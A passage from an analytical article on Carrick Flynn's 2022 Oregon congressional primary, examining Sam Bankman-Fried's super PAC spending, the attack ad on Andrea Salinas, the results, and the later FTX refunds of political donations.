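In an investigation for Oregon Public Broadcasting, VanderHart gave another possible reason for Bankman-Fried's interest in Flynn. Flynn had spent years working on AI governance and pandemics, which both matter a great deal to longtermists. He helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and had studied pandemics since 2015. As a consultant to Open Philanthropy, which paid most or all of the $44,347.50 he earned in 2021, he helped write a pandemic prevention proposal that reached the White House. Congress dropped it from the infrastructure bill, and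 Flynn gave that as a main reason for running.

He also knew people close to Bankman-Fried, as reporters established that spring.

| Person | Documented link to Flynn | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gabe Bankman-Fried, Sam's brother | A friend whom Flynn knew by 2019; his group, Guarding Against Pandemics, endorsed Flynn | Willamette Week, VanderHart |
| Michael Sadowsky, president of Protect Our Future | Gave to Flynn's campaign | VanderHart |
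| The Bankman-Frieds' parents | Both gave the campaign the legal maximum | The Hill |
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy | Flynn's former boss at Oxford; raised money for him online | VanderHart |
| Flynn's wife | Worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017 and 2018, when Sam Bankman-Fried briefly did too | VanderHart |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | A Facebook friend who "liked" one of Flynn's posts from 2018 | Willamette Week |

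The last two links are weak. Flynn's wife worked in Britain and Bankman-Fried in the United States, and Flynn didn't think the two had ever spoken. A click on Facebook is little evidence against his statement that he had "never been in contact with Sam at all". Flynn's friendship with Gabe matters much more. When Willamette Week asked whether he and Gabe had discussed a run for Congress before it began, Flynn came close to saying yes: "I talked to basically everyone before this started".

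The links are real and show how Bankman-Fried could have heard of Flynn and why he might have trusted him, but they don't prove the motive for backing him. Balwit told Salon that the PAC chose Flynn for his work on pandemics. Flynn thought so too, but told VanderHart, "I actually am speculating". Sam Bankman-Fried's full answer to Grisales was "Pandemics are bad; preventing them is good!"

I find the pandemic explanation more likely than the cryptocurrency one because it accounts for the choice of Flynn in particular. Both could be true, though, since a donor could want a pandemic specialist in Congress and also expect him to be receptive to the donor's views on cryptocurrency.

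### Is a seat worth $50 million?

Snyder-Beattie made the fullest public case for spending money on Flynn in *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention* (2022), which he posted on the effective altruists' forum at the start of February, before the PAC had bought any advertising. He estimated that raising $1 million quickly would save Flynn at least 250 hours of telephoning donors, and that spending those hours on voters and policy would raise Flynn's chance of winning by more than two percentage points. If $1 million buys a 2 percent chance of a win, a whole win costs the equivalent of $50 million. He concluded that readers should donate if Flynn would do more good in Congress than $50 million given elsewhere. On these numbers, one person's maximum primary donation of $2,900 had about a 1-in-17,000 chance of deciding the nomination.

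Snyder-Beattie thought the seat was worth far more than that. The Biden administration had proposed a $65 billion pandemic plan that Congress had barely funded. If having Flynn in Congress added even a 1-in-500 chance of passing a plan that large, the average gain would be $130 million. He also noted that Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the year before, 100,000 times the $50 million threshold.

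The second comparison proves very little, since it measures only the size of the budget. The first is more careful but less secure than it looks. Snyder-Beattie acknowledged in a footnote that each extra dollar of such a huge sum would do less good than the last, which might cut the value by as much as a factor of ten. That would leave $13 million, well short of $50 million, and the case would then depend on other good Flynn might do or on the discount being smaller. Both the two percentage points and the 1 in 500 were guesses.

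Some readers of the forum objected. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that the post read "like a marketing piece that I do not trust" and questioned its claim that Flynn had potentially saved thousands of lives by unblocking a vaccination programme in India. Snyder-Beattie went through background documents with Habryka and reported that they both now thought the claim had enough support. Another commenter warned that readers were overrating an unknown candidate with no government experience, and put Flynn's chances at about 5 percent, while others put them at 30 or 40 percent.

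For an Oregonian reading the post, the calculation had a more basic problem, which was that it had little to do with the district. It would apply equally to an open seat in any state where a candidate cared about pandemics. Snyder-Beattie did promise that Flynn would put his constituents' interests above his own, and preventing a pandemic would protect people in Salem as much as anyone. But voters were also choosing someone to deal with their roads, forests and drug prices, and a commenter using the name Oregon Guy asked one of Flynn's admirers which Oregon issues Flynn was best suited to address. McPhillips similarly advised Flynn to "come roll up your sleeves and get involved in the community" before running for office.

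## The attack ad, the vote and what was disclosed afterwards (May 2022 to 2026)

For eleven weeks, Protect Our Future's ads in Oregon had only praised Flynn. On 11 May, six days before the primary, the PAC started attacking Salinas. ProPublica lists $935,705 of spending against her over four days, more than half of it on television. By late August, the PAC had supported 18 candidates around the country and had paid to attack only Salinas.

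### The charge about lobbying

A Facebook version of the ad called Salinas "a lobbyist for a corporation accused of driving up drug prices", according to Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire's Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days*. Her campaign manager, Shannon Geison, replied that Salinas had "never advocated on behalf of any pharmaceutical companies" and had passed legislation meant to lower drug prices. The campaign also emailed supporters about the attack to raise money.

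The best check of the charge came from Flynn's own side. After the vote Daniel Eth, a supporter who had given the legal maximum, posted *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, a reader traced the sources of a video version of the advertisement. A slide calling Salinas a drug company lobbyist cited an article that described her as a lobbyist for public employee unions. The closest support the reader found was a record listing Express Scripts among her 11 clients in 2014, and a $250 contribution from the company in 2018.

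Express Scripts manages drug benefits for insurers and employers and does not make drugs. Her campaign disputed the client record. If the record was right, the Facebook wording was defensible, but "drug company lobbyist" was wrong either way. Geison's denial covered only pharmaceutical companies, so it was narrower than it sounded. The reader concluded that the video was "very misleading", and another forum member who had at first thought the criticism overblown came to agree.

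Willamette Week took the attack as a sign that the race was still close. The attack came late, because Oregon votes by mail and many people had already returned their ballots.

### The result and the final sums

Early returns on 17 May showed Salinas leading Flynn by 41 percent to 19. He conceded shortly before 10 pm and promised to knock on doors for her as a volunteer, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas*. The state's certified count, the *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes* (2022), gave Salinas 26,101 votes and Flynn 13,052, or about 37 percent and 18 percent. Reynolds came third with 7,951 and Smith fourth with 7,064.

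Salinas won all five counties, including Yamhill, where Flynn lived. Her share ranged from 29 percent in Marion County to 48 percent in Clackamas, which includes her home city of Lake Oswego. Flynn's stayed between 17 and 20 percent in every county, which is roughly what one would expect of a candidate whom most voters knew from district-wide advertising.

| Outside spending on Flynn's side | Amount |
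|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, for Flynn | $10,452,690 |
| Protect Our Future, against Salinas | $935,705 |
| House Majority PAC | $939,477 |
| Justice Unites Us | about $846,000 |
| Total | about $13.17 million |

CHC BOLD PAC (2022) announced the next day that Salinas had won "despite being outspent 13 to 1". It seems to have compared the $13 million that outside groups spent for Flynn with only its own spending, which it put at more than $1 million. Outside groups spent about $1.6 million for Salinas, so the ratio of outside spending was about 8 to 1. By 27 April, Flynn's campaign had spent about $300,000 and Salinas's just over $500,000. With those sums included, the ratio was a little over 6 to 1.

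The money on Flynn's side works out at about $1,009 for each vote he received. The equivalent for Salinas is about $61.

### Did the backlash cost Flynn the race?

Two campaign polls suggest how opinion moved. In a poll for West, GQR questioned 400 likely primary voters between 21 and 25 March and found Flynn at 18 percent, with Salinas, West and Reynolds at 6 percent each. Willamette Week's *Cryptocurrency-Backed Democratic Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Leads Race, Opposing Campaign Poll Found* (2022) put the other candidates at 38 percent and undecided voters at 37. All the published figures add up to 111 percent, so at least one of them is wrong. Oregon Catalyst reported that a Public Policy Polling survey of 591 Democrats, conducted for Salinas in early May, found her ahead by 18 percent to 14, with a margin of error of four points.

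Each campaign published the numbers that helped it. West wanted outside groups to spend money supporting him, so a large lead for Flynn suited him. West's campaign manager, Logsdon, said that "the only way the billionaire wins is if no one fights back". Salinas wanted to look like the one candidate who could beat Flynn.

If the polls were accurate, Flynn had 18 percent support in March and 14 percent in early May, and he finished with 18 percent of the vote. His backers spent roughly $9.5 million between the first poll and the vote without raising his share, while Salinas rose from 6 percent to 37. On balance, voters who decided after March chose other candidates.

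This could mean that the money put voters off, or only that it had stopped working because the advertisements had already reached everyone they could persuade. There is some evidence for the first explanation. In the May poll, 26 percent had an unfavourable opinion of Flynn and only 7 percent of Salinas, according to a report in The Hill quoted by a commenter on Eth's post. Another commenter collected social media remarks, including one from a person who had received Flynn's flyers several times a week and said they made it easy to decide to vote against him. But people who post about an election are a poor sample of those who vote in it, and the unfavourable ratings could equally reflect the spotted owl remark or Flynn's voting record. Salinas's unfavourable rating may also have been lower because fewer voters knew her.

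Flynn lost by 13,049 votes. The backlash alone decided the nomination only if at least 6,525 of Salinas's voters, a quarter of her total, would have chosen him had the spending been less conspicuous. If the extra votes had come from the other candidates' supporters instead, he would have needed twice as many. Nothing in either poll suggests that so many voters were close to supporting him. The money also made him known in the first place, and he finished ahead of two experienced officeholders who had no comparable help. The backlash probably lost him votes, but the spending as a whole probably gained him more.

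Eth thought Flynn's inexperience mattered more than the size of the spending. Bankman-Fried had put between $1 million and $2 million behind each of several other candidates that spring, all with more political experience than Flynn. Their opponents also called them tools of the crypto industry, but the charge mostly failed, and several had won or looked likely to. Eth doubted voters would react very differently to $2 million and $10 million. Some commenters disagreed. They argued that the record total drew national reporters to the race and that one donor's dominance made the attack easy. One, who wrote for the news site Puck, wondered how Flynn would have done with only $2 million from the PAC.

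The comparison with other candidates is less helpful than Eth suggests, because the PAC often backed candidates who were already strong, such as Crockett and McBath. Their success is weak evidence of how the same money would affect an unknown candidate.

### Salinas's strengths and BOLD PAC's money

Salinas had advantages unrelated to Flynn's backers. She had helped pass the state's Reproductive Health Equity Act and a bill on drug price transparency. CHC BOLD PAC counted more than 100 endorsements for her in the primary, including Governor Kate Brown, Senator Elizabeth Warren, Planned Parenthood's political arm and The Oregonian.

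A local Democratic organiser, whose group had hosted Flynn at a candidates' event, made the fullest case against him in a reply to Eth. She wrote that he "remained an enigma to the voters" even though as many as three of his advertisements might air in an hour of television. According to his website, he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes, but people came to her asking what he had actually done. By her count, Salinas had received more than 750 contributions from Oregonians, and Flynn fewer than ten from Oregonians outside his family. She clearly preferred Salinas, but she had met the voters, which most of the forum's members had not. She thought Flynn had a chance only because the field was crowded, and that he would have lost by more in a smaller one.

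The political writer Matthew Yglesias gave more weight to BOLD PAC, arguing in the same comments that Flynn was unlucky because his strongest rival was Latina in a year when the group had few other openings to add a Hispanic Democrat to the House. He said BOLD PAC's money made Salinas competitive, and after that each extra million for Flynn helped less. A commenter replied that BOLD PAC had bought nothing until 21 April, when Salinas was already level or ahead, and that a tenth of the outside money could hardly explain a two-to-one win.

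The reply is persuasive about the margin but weaker about the timing. The only published poll from before that date had Salinas at 6 percent, and the one that put her ahead came about two weeks after BOLD PAC's first purchase. Her rise therefore fits Yglesias's account, but it also fits voters simply starting to compare the candidates once their ballots arrived. Gallego, BOLD PAC's chairman, told The Hill he suspected she had done well because his group had been the first to recruit her, although that explanation also gives BOLD PAC credit.

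Another forum post, *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* (2022), compared the result with a 2017 study by the political scientist Adam Bonica, which found that the candidate who raises the most money usually wins a contested primary. Flynn's side had about 90 percent of the money, which by the post's reading of Bonica's chart should have given him about an 85 percent chance of winning. The post concluded that a little early money helps but a "tsunami of cash" does not. One lost race is weak evidence for that. Bonica measured what candidates raise, and a candidate who raises a lot early usually has many supporters already, whereas most of the money behind Flynn came from one man.

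### What the May filings revealed

The super PACs' reports on their April donors, due on 20 May, showed that Bankman-Fried had given House Majority PAC $6 million on 4 April, a week before its support for Flynn became public. The gift made up about three-fifths of the $9.8 million the group raised that month. Bloomberg reported the gift first, and Monahan (2022), in *Nancy Pelosi's House Majority PAC Received $6 Million From Crypto Billionaire*, connected it with Flynn. House Majority PAC did not immediately comment.

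The rivals who suspected in April that Bankman-Fried had given the group money were right, but under the normal reporting schedule voters could not confirm it until after the primary. A later Willamette Week story dates the disclosure 20 April, which must be a misprint for 20 May.

It is harder to say whether the gift bought the support. House Majority PAC broke a ten-year habit one week after receiving it, for a candidate the donor was already spending millions to elect, and never gave a specific reason. The gift was more than six times what the group spent on Flynn, so if this was a trade, the terms favoured House Majority PAC. But a donor who wanted a Democratic House had an obvious reason to give to the party's main House super PAC anyway, and FTX money also went to its Senate counterpart, which had no part in the Oregon race. House Majority PAC may also have helped Flynn to please a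 valuable donor without being asked. Some connection is likely, but proving a bargain would take a message or a witness from inside one of the organisations, which campaign finance reports do not provide.

In October, Willamette Week's *Outside Spending Dominates in Oregon's Congressional Swing Districts* (2022) stated as fact that Bankman-Fried's hint of spending up to $1 billion on elections had convinced Pelosi to support Flynn. Bankman-Fried made that remark on a podcast in the second half of May, more than a month after House Majority PAC bought its advertisements, so it can't have been the reason unless he had said the same thing privately earlier.

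The funding of Justice Unites Us was clearer. Its sole donor was Protect Our Future, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn*. The group did not have to name that donor until after the vote because it began spending only in April. It described its mission as supporting Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, but its only independent expenditure by late May was $846,000 spent on canvassing for Flynn, who is white.

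Justice Unites Us's first filing named a different donor, Protect Our Care, a health care advocacy group in Washington. When the newspaper called, Protect Our Care said it knew nothing about the donation. Justice Unites Us then filed a correction on 24 May and called the mistake a "typo". That is plausible because the names are similar, and the error came too late to mislead voters. The timing of the spending mattered more. If Protect Our Future had paid the canvassers itself, voters would have seen its name. Including the canvassing, it supplied about 93 percent of the outside money spent on Flynn's side, which had appeared to come from three groups.

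### The autumn campaign and the FTX refund

House Majority PAC switched to Salinas for the general election. ProPublica's *Oregon's 6th District House Race* (2022) and its list of the PAC's purchases together show at least $2.7 million spent supporting her or opposing her Republican opponent, Erickson. That was nearly three times what the PAC had spent on Flynn. BOLD PAC also bought advertisements against Erickson.

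Bankman-Fried was largely absent that autumn. Willamette Week, citing Slate, reported that national Democrats were spending money where they had expected him to, including in the 6th District. In *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6* (2022), an Oregon Democrat complained to Flynn's donors that Salinas's supporters had used up money answering "a tsunami of ads, including untrue attacks", and that she now faced a very tight race against a multimillionaire, which she went on to win.

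FTX filed for bankruptcy that month. Bankman-Fried had used its customers' money to cover risky bets by his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The people running the bankrupt company tried to recover the political donations. *FTX Settles With Congressional PACs In Ch. 11* (Lever, 2024) reported that House Majority PAC agreed in November 2024 to a $6 million settlement, equal to the full April gift. It was the largest part of the $14.5 million that FTX recovered from political groups that month, according to The Defiant's *FTX Debtors Retrieve $14.5M of Political Donations* (2024).

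Other groups took longer. Future Forward, the main super PAC behind Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, handed over $3.35 million in February 2025, according to NOTUS's *Political Committees Are Still Forfeiting Crypto Kingpins' Tainted Contributions*. The refunds were meant to compensate people who lost money in the collapse. House Majority PAC's repayment is not evidence of why Bankman-Fried gave the $6 million.

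### Lessons people drew

Flynn's supporters disagreed about whether to try again. Eth was encouraged that a candidate with so many avoidable weaknesses had finished second of nine, and advised future candidates to hold local office first and vote in every election. He guessed that more than 30 percent of American effective altruists would have a decent chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to it. A commenter pointed out that Flynn had received only half the winner's vote, which makes second place look less impressive.

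Another commenter estimated what the spending had cost per expected seat. Metaculus forecasters had given Flynn a 30 percent chance of winning the nomination, and the commenter assumed he would have had 5 percent without the money. With an 80 percent chance of then winning in November, $13 million for those 25 extra points comes to about $65 million per expected seat. Someone replied that the size of the defeat implied a chance closer to 10 percent, which would raise the cost to $325 million, far above the $50 million Snyder-Beattie had used as his threshold in February. A single defeat can't establish which estimate was right, though a two-to-one margin makes the lower one more believable.

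Some effective altruists also regretted how the community had decided to back Flynn. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, estimated that individual effective altruists had given his campaign about $900,000. He still thought donating had been reasonable but worried about how quickly people had come to support the idea. One early donor replied that he might not have given if he had known that a super PAC would spend millions. In a comment on Eth's post, a volunteer who had also given the maximum admitted keeping quiet about the bad press and the lack of local donors, partly for fear of hurting Flynn's chances. In July, *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* (2022) argued that the movement should stop running its own candidates and try to influence existing officials instead.

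When outside groups spent heavily in Oregon's neighbouring 3rd District two years later, OPB (2024), the state's public broadcaster, cited Flynn's defeat as evidence that such spending "only goes so far with Portland-area Democrats". It put the super PAC's spending on Flynn's race at more than $7 million, but the actual figure was $11.4 million. But Maxine Dexter, the candidate who benefited from the outside spending in the 3rd District, won her primary the following month. Like Salinas in 2022, Dexter was a sitting state representative.
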